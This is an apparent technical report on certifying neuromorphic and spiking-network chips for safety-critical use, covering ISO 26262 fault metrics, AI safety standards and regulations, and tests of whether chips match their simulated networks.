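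For a clocked chip, a maker can avoid much of this work by checking the result, which means reading back the chip's configuration, running the chip against an independent software model and comparing every spike. That would catch a mapping error but not poor training, because a poorly trained network would still match its own model. A mixed-signal chip has no exact reference to compare with, and its calibration software runs again for every device, so the maker needs strong evidence that this software works correctly. On-chip learning is even harder to accommodate, because the learning rule acts as a development tool that keeps changing the network after engineers have made their final checks.

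### The single-point fault metric

Once the maker has a fault model, ISO 26262 requires a calculation of how many faults could cause harm without a check catching them. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, a method for keeping safety cases up to date, use this single-point fault metric:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

The sums cover all safety-related hardware that serves a given safety goal, and λ is the total failure rate. λ_SPF is the rate of single-point faults, which directly violate the goal in a part that has no check. λ_RF is the rate of residual faults, which a part's check fails to catch. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) gives a steering example in which a motor driver fails dangerously at 28 FIT and a check on the current catches 90 per cent of the failures, leaving a residual rate of 2.8 FIT.

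A companion metric covers latent faults, such as a broken check that nobody notices until the part it protects also fails. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* lists the metric's thresholds.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | no target | no target |
| ASIL B | at least 90% (recommended) | at least 60% (recommended) |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
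| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

According to Munir, the standard defines a safe fault as one that does not considerably raise the probability of violating a safety goal. Whether a fault is safe therefore depends on the goal as well as the circuit. Suppose the checks on the chip in the braking example catch 90 per cent of the dangerous faults, and the chip's total failure rate of 600 FIT is divided as follows.

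| Effect of the fault | Rate | For missed braking | For false braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses positive readings | 120 FIT | dangerous | safe |
| Creates positive readings | 60 FIT | safe | dangerous |
| Makes readings erratic | 180 FIT | dangerous | dangerous |
| Changes no reading | 240 FIT | safe | safe |
| Dangerous in total | – | 300 FIT | 240 FIT |
| Dangerous and not caught | – | 30 FIT | 24 FIT |
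| Single-point fault metric | – | 95% | 96% |

The chip meets the ASIL B threshold for missed braking but not the ASIL C threshold for false braking, although false braking has the lower rate of uncaught faults. Both rates are within the budget of 30 FIT. If the carmaker passes the 97 per cent target down to the chip supplier, the checks have to catch 92.5 per cent of the faults that cause false braking.

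Whether a fault is safe or dangerous depends on the product. In a fall detector that only calls a relative, faults that create false alarms may well be safe. The classification also depends on the network, because a disturbance to a neuron's potential lasts much longer with a leak factor of 0.99 than with 0.8. The same flipped bit can therefore be harmless under one set of trained parameters and dangerous under another. Retraining the network may require a new analysis even if the chip stays the same.

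Chip suppliers state the use they assume for a chip and let the customer adjust the failure metrics. In Texas Instruments' (2022) failure analysis of an automotive chip, for example, the metrics change with the diagnostics the customer selects. A neuromorphic supplier would also have to let the customer enter the trained network.

An analyst who doesn't know the application can only count every wrong output as dangerous. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) did roughly this for a conventional neural processor, comparing the outputs of runs with and without an injected fault. ASIL D would allow only 0.1 to 0.23 corrupted outputs per million billion inferences, depending on the processor's size, and the processor exceeded that limit. The result probably overstates the harm, since an output can change slightly without changing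 what a car does.

The metric can also understate a circuit's safety, and careful analysis can raise it as much as an extra safety mechanism would. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues calculated it for a small data queue whose memory had an error-correcting code. A first estimate, which treated all faults in the unprotected decoder as dangerous, gave 85.35 per cent. Closer analysis showed that only about half of those faults could violate the safety goal, which raised the figure to 90.60 per cent with no change to the circuit.

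Grosse and colleagues then enlarged the queue from 16 entries to 1,024, and the metric rose to 97.17 per cent even though the queue was no safer. By their fault counts, the dangerous faults that no check catches increased from about 1,000 to about 18,000, mainly in the unprotected control logic. The percentage improved only because the protected memory grew faster. Neuromorphic chips hold so much memory that a designer could protect the weights, leave the neuron circuits without any check and still report a high percentage. The separate limit in FIT guards against this, so an assessor should ask for both the percentage and the FIT figure.

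### What the ASIL B certificates cover

Several conventional neural processors have passed an ISO 26262 assessment. Most are designs that chipmakers license and build into their own chips. aiMotive (2023) announced the first ASIL B certificate for such a design, and Expedera (2024) and VeriSilicon (2025) followed. *Functional Safety Solutions* (fschirrmeister, 2022) describes how Hailo took a finished chip through a similar process with help from Cadence, the design-software company on whose website the account appears.

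| Product | What it is | Assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiMotive aiWare4 | Licensed design | TÜV Nord | ASIL B certificate, June 2023 |
| Expedera Origin | Licensed design | SGS-TÜV | ASIL B certificate, July 2024 |
| VeriSilicon VIP9000NanoOi-FS | Licensed design | SGS-TÜV Saar | ASIL B certificate, December 2025 |
| Hailo-8 | Finished chip | Unnamed body reviewed the safety concept | "Compliant" with ASIL B; no certificate shown |

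Each certificate applies to the named hardware design. It means an assessor accepted, for an assumed use, how the company developed the design and how the design handles hardware faults. The chipmaker still has to build the design into a chip and a module and analyse the result. Flaherty makes this point about aiWare4 in *First ASIL B certification for neural processor IP*, and reports that aiMotive developed the accompanying software to ASIL B standards, which is a weaker claim than certification. None of these certificates covers a trained network, so aiWare4's hardware certificate would remain valid even if a carmaker loaded a network that never recognises pedestrians.

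The Hailo account best shows the work involved. The team devised a protection scheme for on-chip memory that took up much less area than parity bits or error-correcting codes. It estimated the failure metrics early from a predecessor chip, injected faults, corrected the defects this uncovered before freezing the design, and wrote a safety manual for customers. The chip is a "safety element out of context", the standard's term for a part that a supplier develops for an assumed use without knowing the final vehicle. Developers of a digital neuromorphic chip with fixed weights could follow the same steps, since such a chip also combines a lot of memory with repetitive logic.

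Licensed designs can be certified above ASIL B, although Flaherty writes that this is the highest level they can reach. Fraunhofer IMS's *RISC-V processor AIRISC-SAFETY certified »ASIL-D ready« by SGS-TÜV Saar GmbH* describes a licensed conventional processor with a December 2022 certificate for the top level. Cost is a more likely reason neural processors stop at ASIL B, since running a large array of arithmetic units in lockstep would double its area.

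ASIL B would not be enough for the braking example, where preventing false braking requires ASIL C. Munir describes a workaround called decomposition, in which two independent parts share a safety goal and each can have a lower level. ISO 26262 allows ASIL C to be split into ASIL B for one part and ASIL A for the other. The car already has two detectors, but the current design doesn't qualify because the brake controller ignores the fallback detector until a check finds a fault. If the controller braked only when both detectors saw a pedestrian, either detector could prevent a false braking command, but it could also prevent a necessary one.

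No neuromorphic chip appears to hold an equivalent certificate as of December 2026. Suppliers of conventional neural processors announce their certificates prominently, so the lack of any such announcement for a neuromorphic chip is fairly good evidence that none has been certified. Fraunhofer IIS, a sister institute of the one behind AIRISC-SAFETY, has built a 1,024-neuron spiking chip called SENNA, which it promotes in *Neurons cast in silicon* for speed and energy efficiency. BrainChip has qualified the AKD1500 for industrial and military environments. Environmental qualification tests whether a chip withstands conditions such as heat and vibration, but does not measure how often it fails dangerously.

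The closest thing to a certificate is the software for preparing for certification described in SC-NeuroCore's *Safety Certification Guide*. The software generates fault trees, compliance tables and failure-rate predictions for neuromorphic designs, and is aimed at levels as high as ASIL D and DAL A. It predicts a component's failure rate by multiplying a base rate by factors for temperature, environment and quality. These predictions give the total λ in the metric's denominator. To calculate the numerator, the maker still needs to know the application and the trained network, and to analyse how each fault affects the network.

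## Applying the standards and laws written for AI

ISO 26262 does not apply when every circuit works but the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. Standards bodies and regulators have written newer documents for such failures. Whether these documents apply depends mainly on what a system does and how it learned, so they cover most spiking networks. It is harder to decide what terms such as "dataset" and "deployed model" mean for a chip that receives events, keeps a state and perhaps computes with analogue quantities.

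### Road vehicles

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in series-production road vehicles except mopeds, and addresses random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", such as failing to detect a person in a dark coat. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, so assessors may apply a different edition to cars now in design.

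The document focuses on machine learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, so a spiking network trained from examples is in scope. In a draft from August 2024, ISO explains that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or the development process. The maker must instead write an assurance argument for each project. This lets a neuromorphic team propose methods that suit spiking networks, but the assessor has few agreed criteria for judging them.

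According to ISO's contents list, the published edition has clauses on deriving requirements, choosing the AI technology, managing datasets, testing, safety analysis and operation. The clause on requirements includes defining the input space, which is the range of inputs the system must handle. For a network that treats each image separately, that can be a range of images. In the braking example, a detector with a leak factor of 0.99 also retains traces of the last 460 milliseconds, so its input space has to consist of sequences, such as a pedestrian appearing half a second after an oncoming headlamp. A test that resets the network before every reading would not show how it behaves on the road, where it runs without those resets.

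The clause on datasets raises a related problem, because a stream of events has no natural division into examples. At 50 readings a second, the 39-hour driving dataset mentioned earlier would give about seven million readings. But consecutive readings are nearly alike, so the number of independent examples is far smaller. If the maker splits the readings at random between training and testing, nearly every test reading will closely match one in the training set, and the test score will be too high. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other avoids this. The maker should also record the camera's sensitivity settings, since the same scene produces different events under different settings.

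The standards are harder to apply to analogue weights. For malfunctions, ISO's draft adapts the parts of ISO 26262 on systems, software and supporting processes, but does not name the parts on hardware and semiconductors. The designer of a memristor-based chip therefore still has to propose a fault analysis. The annex on the "target execution environment" is the natural place to argue that a mixed-signal chip behaves like the network its maker trained.

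For that argument, the maker would have to test every chip after calibration, not just a sample. If 300 sampled chips all pass, the maker can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of chips would fail. In a fleet of a million cars, up to 10,000 could still have an unacceptable detector.

### General industry

Makers of industrial equipment can start with ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

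A neuromorphic product may meet safety requirements most easily by using a conventional safety function. A spiking network could steer a warehouse robot, for example, while an ordinary laser scanner stops the robot whenever a person comes too close. The scanner then has to meet the safety requirement, and engineers can apply the established standards to it in full.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the missing evidence. For Class III, nobody has yet identified such methods. A fixed-weight spiking detector on a clocked chip plausibly belongs in Class II, along with conventional perception networks. A mixed-signal chip that learns in use is closer to Class III.

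A three-part successor, TS 22440, will add requirements. A notice from Britain's standards body, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, says the general safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a companion to existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Makers can use the drafts for planning but cannot yet claim conformity with TS 22440.

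According to BSI, the series' proposed scope covers all types of AI technology unless a clause specifies otherwise. That could include a spiking controller whose designer set the weights by hand, which documents limited to machine learning would not cover.

### Aviation

The draft aviation standard is much narrower. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on it together since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The date has slipped twice, first from June 2026, given in the committee slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), and then from the third quarter, given in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). SAE's first ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

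According to the slides, which describe the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only supervised learning with a model that does not adapt in service, and only up to DAL C. If the hazard analysis calls for DAL A or B, the applicant cannot use the standard. A spiking network with fixed weights can qualify if its developers trained it on labelled examples, either directly or by converting a conventional network.

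The applicant has to define the boundary of the "machine learning constituent", which consists of the trained models and the data processing they need to run. For a spiking network, the constituent should include the code that sorts events into time steps, the leak factors and thresholds, and the rule for resetting the neurons. Changing any of these can alter the output even if the weights stay the same.

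The term "non-adaptive" also needs interpretation. Membrane potentials change at every step, and in some neuron models the threshold rises after a spike and then falls back. Neither process changes what the network learned in training, so it is sensible to treat both as temporary state rather than adaptation. The applicant can support this reading by showing that a reset always returns the network to the same condition.

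The draft fits mixed-signal chips poorly. The slides treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and the supporting hardware as "random hardware", apparently meaning a source of random failures. Mismatch between analogue circuits fits neither category, because it can make the network on one chip unacceptable even though no part has failed.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, cites the ED-324 draft in its first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

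The first proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. A network trained before release with a spike-timing rule and no labels could therefore come under EASA's rules, but its developer could not use ED-324 to show compliance.

EASA's guidance covers more systems than its proposed rules do. The latest issue of its concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "Level 3" systems. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with one, and Level 3 covers advanced automation in which the person may be absent. A drone maker who trains a spiking flight controller by reinforcement learning can therefore consult the guidance. The industry committee plans to report by mid-2027 on how ED-324 would have to change for such systems.

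### The EU AI Act

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs and may adapt after deployment. The definition does not depend on the type of network or chip, so it covers spiking networks.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already come under EU product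 safety law, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. The EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, as EASA is now doing. The maker of the braking system in the example would therefore consult vehicle regulations. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, so it matters more to the maker of, say, a neuromorphic heart monitor.

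Three articles of the EU AI Act need interpretation for neuromorphic systems. Article 10, on data, raises the same question as ISO/PAS 8800 about what counts as an example. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, where "event" means an occurrence that matters for safety, not a change in brightness at one pixel. At 66 million camera events a second and 8 bytes each, a full recording would take up 1.9 terabytes an hour. A practical log would contain the network's outputs, failed checks and resets, with short stretches of raw events around each incident.

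Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life. This is hard for analogue circuits, because their behaviour changes with temperature and age. The maker would need to state the permitted operating range and show that accuracy holds across it.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Fixed-weight spiking network | Points to settle with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, marked for revision | Covered | Earlier input, division of event data, differences between analogue chips |
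| TR 5469 | Published as guidance | Covered | Technology class |
| TS 22440 | Draft | Covered | Use with IEC 61508 for analogue hardware |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, up to DAL C | Covered if training is supervised | Meaning of "non-adaptive", boundary of the constituent, differences between analogue chips |
| EASA's first proposal | Under review after comments | Covered if it learned from data | Route to compliance for unsupervised training |
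| EU AI Act | In force, high-risk duties postponed | Covered | Division of event data, content of logs, consistency of analogue circuits |

### The case that AI rules fail for neuromorphic systems

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) is much more pessimistic, arguing that AI regulation relies on assumptions that hold for conventional networks but not for neuromorphic systems.

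Kashif and colleagues first criticize the use of computing power as a measure of risk. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs). The work of an event-driven chip does not translate neatly into FLOPs, so they conclude that a powerful system could escape such thresholds.

They also argue that auditors need weights they can inspect. If a chip changes its own weights while running, it soon no longer matches the network the auditor examined. Small differences in weights can also change how the whole network behaves, which makes experiments hard to repeat. They even write that "audit and certification become obsolete". They think existing methods for explaining a network's decisions would not help much, because an auditor would have to correlate spikes from millions of neurons at microsecond resolution.

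Regulators expect developers to document a system's training data before release. A device that learns continuously from its surroundings has no separate training phase, so its developers may not know what it learned from, whether the people recorded had consented, or whether the data introduced bias.

### How well the argument holds up

The compute threshold has almost no bearing on safety-critical devices. It applies to general-purpose models, such as large language models, while the Act classifies a medical device or a braking system by its use, regardless of how much compute its training took. That compute is also likely to be far below the threshold. Suppose a spiking detector has 10 million weights, each used once per time step, and runs 20 time steps per reading. Training it with 100 passes over seven million readings, at about six operations each time a weight is used, takes 8.4 ×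 10¹⁷ operations. That is about one twelve-millionth of the threshold, and a conventional detector of similar size would also be far below it.

The argument is stronger for a general-purpose model trained on spiking hardware. If only 5 per cent of neurons fire at each step, an event-driven chip does roughly a twentieth of the operations of a conventional chip, and many of them are integer additions. Regulators would then have to decide which operations to count. That problem concerns the oversight of very large models and has little bearing on safety-critical functions such as a car's braking.

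Kashif and colleagues take their main evidence on efficiency from NorthPole, IBM's digital accelerator for conventional neural networks. The chip does not spike or learn while running. In the test they cite, it ran a language model with three billion parameters, using 4-bit weights and activations. Such a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), or about six billion operations per token, which can be counted on either chip.

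The headline result, that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia H100 processor, depends heavily on how many requests each system served at once. Sixteen NorthPole cards serving 28 requests produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. One H100 serving a single request, in the setting that gave its shortest delay, produced 406 tokens a second on 700 watts. The ratio is the product of 28 times as many requests, about 2.5 times the speed on each, and slightly lower power. An H100 that served more requests at once would use much less energy per token, though each user would wait longer.

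The paper also cites Intel's Loihi 2, which does use spikes. It needs about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a graphics processor with similar accuracy. This is better evidence that spiking chips can save energy, but it doesn't show that regulators would overlook a dangerous system.

Some of the rules the paper discusses were not in force when it appeared. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind its "AI diffusion" export rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The paper lists Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among binding laws, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing.

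The argument about weights is stronger, but only for some chips. A clocked digital chip with fixed weights gives repeatable results, so it is as easy to audit as a conventional neural processor. A clocked digital chip that learns can be just as easy to audit while its learning is switched off.

The Act also relies less on inspecting weights than Kashif and colleagues suggest. Article 11 covers technical documentation. Article 13, which they cite for the duty to document a system's internal logic, covers information for the organisations that use the system. An outside assessor can demand access to the trained parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

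Conventional neural networks are also hard to explain and specify. Goodloe doubts that explanations of a network's inner workings do much for assurance even in conventional systems, although they help developers find faults. Being able to state precisely what the network should do matters more. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Engineers know how to build such systems without neural networks, so they can write checkable requirements for a network that does the same job. A spiking network for collision avoidance could therefore be easier to assure than a conventional one that recognises pedestrians.

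Kashif and colleagues are right about devices that keep learning, but the industry draft for aviation excludes such devices rather than trying to certify them with unsuitable methods. This protects passengers but leaves the makers of learning chips without an agreed route to approval. Kashif and colleagues do not discuss this gap because, as they acknowledge, their paper mostly leaves sector-specific rules aside.

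The most useful proposal is to classify systems by whether their weights are fixed, keep changing or depend on analogue state, and to adjust the assessment accordingly. Another is for chips to log the share of weights that change, which would help with devices that learn. A third proposal, to publish the energy used per inference, would let buyers compare chips but provides no evidence of safety, since a detector can use very little energy and still miss pedestrians.

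The table includes the assumptions that Kashif and colleagues challenge, along with others that cause difficulty in the standards.

| Assumption | Neuromorphic fact | Consequence | Workable substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute means more risk | Spikes do not map neatly onto FLOPs, and safety-critical networks are usually small | The threshold provides no information about a braking or medical function | Grade the system by its use and the severity of its failures |
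| An auditor can inspect stable weights | Many chips have fixed weights, but some keep learning | An audit of a learning chip becomes outdated | Fix the weights and verify them with a checksum, or log and limit every change |
| Developers can document all training data before release | This holds for fixed weights but not for learning in use | The record is incomplete after the first update | Disable learning in safety functions, or record what the device learns from |
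| The same input always gives the same output | Membrane potentials carry over from earlier input | Tests on isolated readings miss some failures | Test whole sequences, with a realistic lead-in before each hazard |
| A dataset consists of separate examples | An event camera produces a continuous stream | Random splits put near-copies in both training and test sets | Assign whole drives to one set, and record the camera settings |
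| Every copy of the model behaves alike | Analogue circuits differ from chip to chip and change with temperature | Approval of one chip says little about the next | Test each calibrated chip across its permitted temperature range |

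## Showing that the chip runs the intended network on time

Engineers usually train a spiking network in a simulator on an ordinary computer, and they run many of their tests there too. The car runs the network on a chip, so the simulator's results apply to the car only if the chip gives nearly the same readings on time.

### Why a chip can disagree with the simulator

Rounding is the most obvious cause. Simulators usually store a weight as a 32-bit number, while a chip may use only three to eight bits. With three bits, a weight can take seven evenly spaced values. The neuron in the first worked example had weights of 0.5 and 0.4. If 0.5 is the largest of the seven values, 0.4 rounds to 0.333. The potential at step 4 is then 0.989 instead of 1.056, and the neuron never fires.

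The effect of a numerical error depends less on its size than on whether it moves a neuron's potential across its firing threshold. *SpikeQ* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.99 between accuracy and the number of spikes that rounding adds or removes. The size of the numerical error predicted accuracy much less well.

A chip may also perform the same operations in a different order. If it adds the new input before applying the leak instead of afterwards, the potential at step 4 of the example reaches only 0.845, and the neuron again does not spike.

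Reset rules also differ. Some neurons return to 0 after a spike, while others subtract the threshold and keep the remainder. With a threshold of 1, a neuron that reaches 1.9 keeps 0.9 under the second rule, so an input of 0.3 at the next step makes it fire again (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.02). If it had reset to 0, the same input would only bring it to 0.3.

Some chips lose spikes that a simulator would always deliver. BrainScaleS-2 has minimal buffers for its internal spike traffic, so it drops spikes if congestion continues, according to *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025). *Mapping and Scheduling Spiking Neural Networks On Segmented Ladder Bus Architectures* (2025) reports that one shared-bus design lost more than half its spikes when nothing spread out the traffic. Scheduling prevented the losses but delayed the spikes.

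Nominally identical circuits on a mixed-signal chip behave differently. *Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers* (2021) measured 256 such synapses on one core of a DYNAP-SE chip. Their time constant, the time a signal takes to fade to 37 per cent, was 30 ± 4 milliseconds. After 30 milliseconds, a synapse with a time constant of 26 milliseconds retains 32 per cent of its signal, and one with 34 milliseconds retains 41 per cent.

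Manufacturing variation can change a neuron's firing pattern as well as its firing rate. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) simulated this variation in a very low-power analogue neuron. Firing rates varied by 36 per cent, and a few neurons fired in bursts instead of single spikes. Larger currents made the neurons much more uniform but used more energy.

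### Measured differences between simulator and chip

Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*. They developed a file format, NIR, that describes a spiking network independently of any simulator or chip, and used it to move trained networks between seven simulators and four digital chips. One network recognised handwritten digits from event-camera recordings, and another identified seven Braille characters from an artificial fingertip's signals.

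Lísková, Vedmedenko and colleagues moved a network that recognises the hand shapes of the American Sign Language alphabet to the first-generation SpiNNaker (*Neuromorphic visual attention for Sign-language recognition on SpiNNaker*, 2026). An, Cai and colleagues used the mixed-signal DYNAP-SE for a network that classified an air traffic control task as easy or hard based on brain signals and eye movements (*Neuromorphic Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Load Classification*, 2025).

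| Task | Chip | Accuracy in simulator | Accuracy on chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Loihi 2 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Digits | Speck | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Braille, reset to 0 | SpiNNaker2 | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Braille, reset to 0 | Loihi 2 | 95.0% | 48.6% |
| Braille, threshold subtracted | SpiNNaker2 | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Braille, threshold subtracted | Xylo | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| Sign language, event camera | SpiNNaker | 92.3% | 83.1% |
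| Sign language, converted images | SpiNNaker | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Easy or hard task | DYNAP-SE | 80.6% | 73.5% |

The digit network transferred well because it uses a rate code and passes spikes only forwards, so a shifted spike has little effect. The Braille network has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's spikes back into the same layer, so a small discrepancy can grow from one step to the next. The Braille percentages are consistent with a test set of 140 samples, in which case the gain on SpiNNaker2 is two samples and the loss on Loihi 2 is 65.

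Intel's Lava simulator, which reproduces Loihi 2 bit for bit, gave the same 48.6 per cent, so the chip was working correctly. The network it ran differed from the trained one, partly because Loihi 2 fires each spike one step later than most other platforms. Pedersen and colleagues also blame rounding. They did not retrain the networks to allow for rounding, which might have recovered some accuracy.

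A forward-only network can also lose accuracy, as the sign-language results show. Lísková and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to rounding and partly to differences in the neuron and synapse models. Those differences may matter more than the researchers suggest, since the digit network lost almost no accuracy on SpiNNaker2 with 8-bit weights.

An and colleagues roughly break down the accuracy loss on a mixed-signal chip. Rounding the weights to three bits reduced accuracy from 80.6 to 76.9 per cent in simulation, and moving to the chip reduced it further to 73.5. The chip's test set seems to include trials used to train the network, so the true loss may be larger.

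Over five identical runs, the chip's accuracy varied by only 0.6 percentage points. But two runs can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so to measure repeatability, a tester has to count how often the chip gives the same answer to the same input.

Moving a network from a simulator to a chip does not always reduce its performance. *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025) found that networks for two simple control tasks did as well on the chip as in the simulator, or slightly better.

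### Differences between copies and temperatures

Calibration reduces device variation by adjusting each circuit's settings until it behaves as intended. *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (2012) shows the effect on an early chip called Spikey. Before calibration, the middle 60 per cent of neurons had time constants between 10.3 and 22.1 milliseconds. Calibration narrowed this range to between 10.6 and 12.0 milliseconds, but it failed on two neurons, which the experimenters left out. A carmaker would need a limit on how many neurons per chip may fail calibration.

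Calibration must also hold after a restart. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports that, on an early BrainScaleS system, most of the variation left after calibration came from trial-to-trial changes in the analogue storage of the settings. A tester should therefore reload the settings between runs.

Evidence from several physical copies of a chip is scarce. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) repeated an experiment on three then-current and three older Spikey chips, calibrating each separately. The results agreed qualitatively, but the experiment did not measure accuracy on a task.

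Other researchers simulate the copies. In *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* (2026), accuracy held steady until neuron parameters varied by more than 10 per cent. It fell at 20 per cent, but using two neurons in place of each one restored it. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports variation of up to 20 per cent on DYNAP-SE. An and colleagues used 20 neurons for each answer. If the variations are independent, averaging that many neurons reduces 20 per cent variation to about 4.5 per cent.

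Averaging does not remove a change that affects all neurons alike, such as the drop in signal strength as a chip warms up. In *Beyond Noise*, Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) heated one BrainScaleS-2 chip from 40 to 90 °C with a heat gun while it recognised ten spoken words. They used the chip's non-spiking mode, in which its analogue circuits multiply and add. Signals weakened overall, and each neuron's average error also shifted, with the size and direction of the shift varying between neurons. These systematic changes did more damage than random noise.

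Networks trained in simulation were most accurate near the temperature at which Summ and colleagues had calibrated the chip. Networks trained with the chip in the loop often did better below that temperature, but their accuracy fell quickly above it, so for these networks the maker should calibrate the chip towards the top of its operating range.

A chip can also compensate for temperature while running. In *Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology* (2024), the accuracy of a digit-recognition chip fell to 77.7 per cent at 10 °C and 70.9 per cent at 60 °C. Adjusting the voltage used to read the weights as the temperature changed kept accuracy above 81 per cent across this range. Neither study tested temperatures below 10 °C, although cars must also work in colder weather.

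### A conformance procedure

The maker can split the comparison into two parts. The first compares the training simulator with an exact software model of the chip that reproduces its rounding, update order and reset. This part would have revealed the Loihi 2 problem without any hardware, and it can cover the whole test set. The second compares the exact model with the physical chip. Lava can serve as the exact model for Loihi 2, and the Rockpool software includes one for Xylo.

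If the chip's results are repeatable, the second comparison should cover every spike and allow no differences. If any spikes differ, the engineer can start looking for the cause at the first one. Speck and SpiNNaker2 are digital but not fully deterministic, so they cannot be tested this way.

Comparing only firing rates is a weaker test. Pedersen and colleagues used cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sets of rates are proportional. A neuron that fires at steps 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 3 has the same rate, so the measure does not detect the delay. The similarity also stays at 1 if every neuron fires twice as often.

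Comparing only final answers can also miss changes in spiking activity. *Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that different ways of rounding produced substantially different firing patterns at the same accuracy. The pedestrian detector might still be correct but run late because it sends many more spikes.

When the chip cannot match the reference network exactly, the tolerance should come from the safety requirement. In the braking example, R1 allows five misses in the first eight readings. The maker could assign three of these to the reference network, one to leftover state (the limit in R6) and one to differences between the chip and the reference. The chip would then pass a clip if no more than one of its eight readings differed from the reference.

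| | Repeatable digital chip | Other digital chip | Mixed-signal chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Exact model | Exact model | Model that meets R1 with the margin above |
| Comparison | Every spike | Readings, plus spike counts per layer | Readings, plus average rates of neuron groups |
| Tolerance | None | One reading in eight | One reading in eight |
| Runs per clip | 2, to confirm repeatability | 300, with varied traffic | 300, reloading the settings between runs |
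| Chips | A few from different production batches, then a factory logic test on all | Same | Every chip, after calibration |
| Temperature | Both ends of the range | Both ends of the range | Both ends, the calibration point and steps between, including during warm-up |

Simulated copies of the chip can help the maker choose a robust design before production. For example, *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) tested networks on 20 simulated chips that were not used in training. However, such simulations cannot replace tests on the finished chips.

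Testing one mixed-signal chip on 50 clips of 160 milliseconds, with 300 runs of each, takes 40 minutes at each temperature, or over three hours for five temperatures, not counting the time to reload settings or heat and cool the chip. To test every chip, a maker of a million cars would probably have to reduce the number of runs and justify the weaker evidence.

### How spike traffic causes delay

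Spikes that share a link have to wait for one another. *The Impact of On-chip Communication on Memory Technologies for Neuromorphic Systems* (2018) gives a simple model of this delay. If a spike takes time *l* to cross the network and occupies the shared link for time *o*, the first spike arrives after *l*, the second after *l* + *o*, and the *n*th after *l* + (*n* − 1)*o*. With *l* = 50 nanoseconds and *o* = 10 nanoseconds, a lone spike takes 50 nanoseconds, but the last of 10,000 simultaneous spikes takes 0.1 milliseconds.

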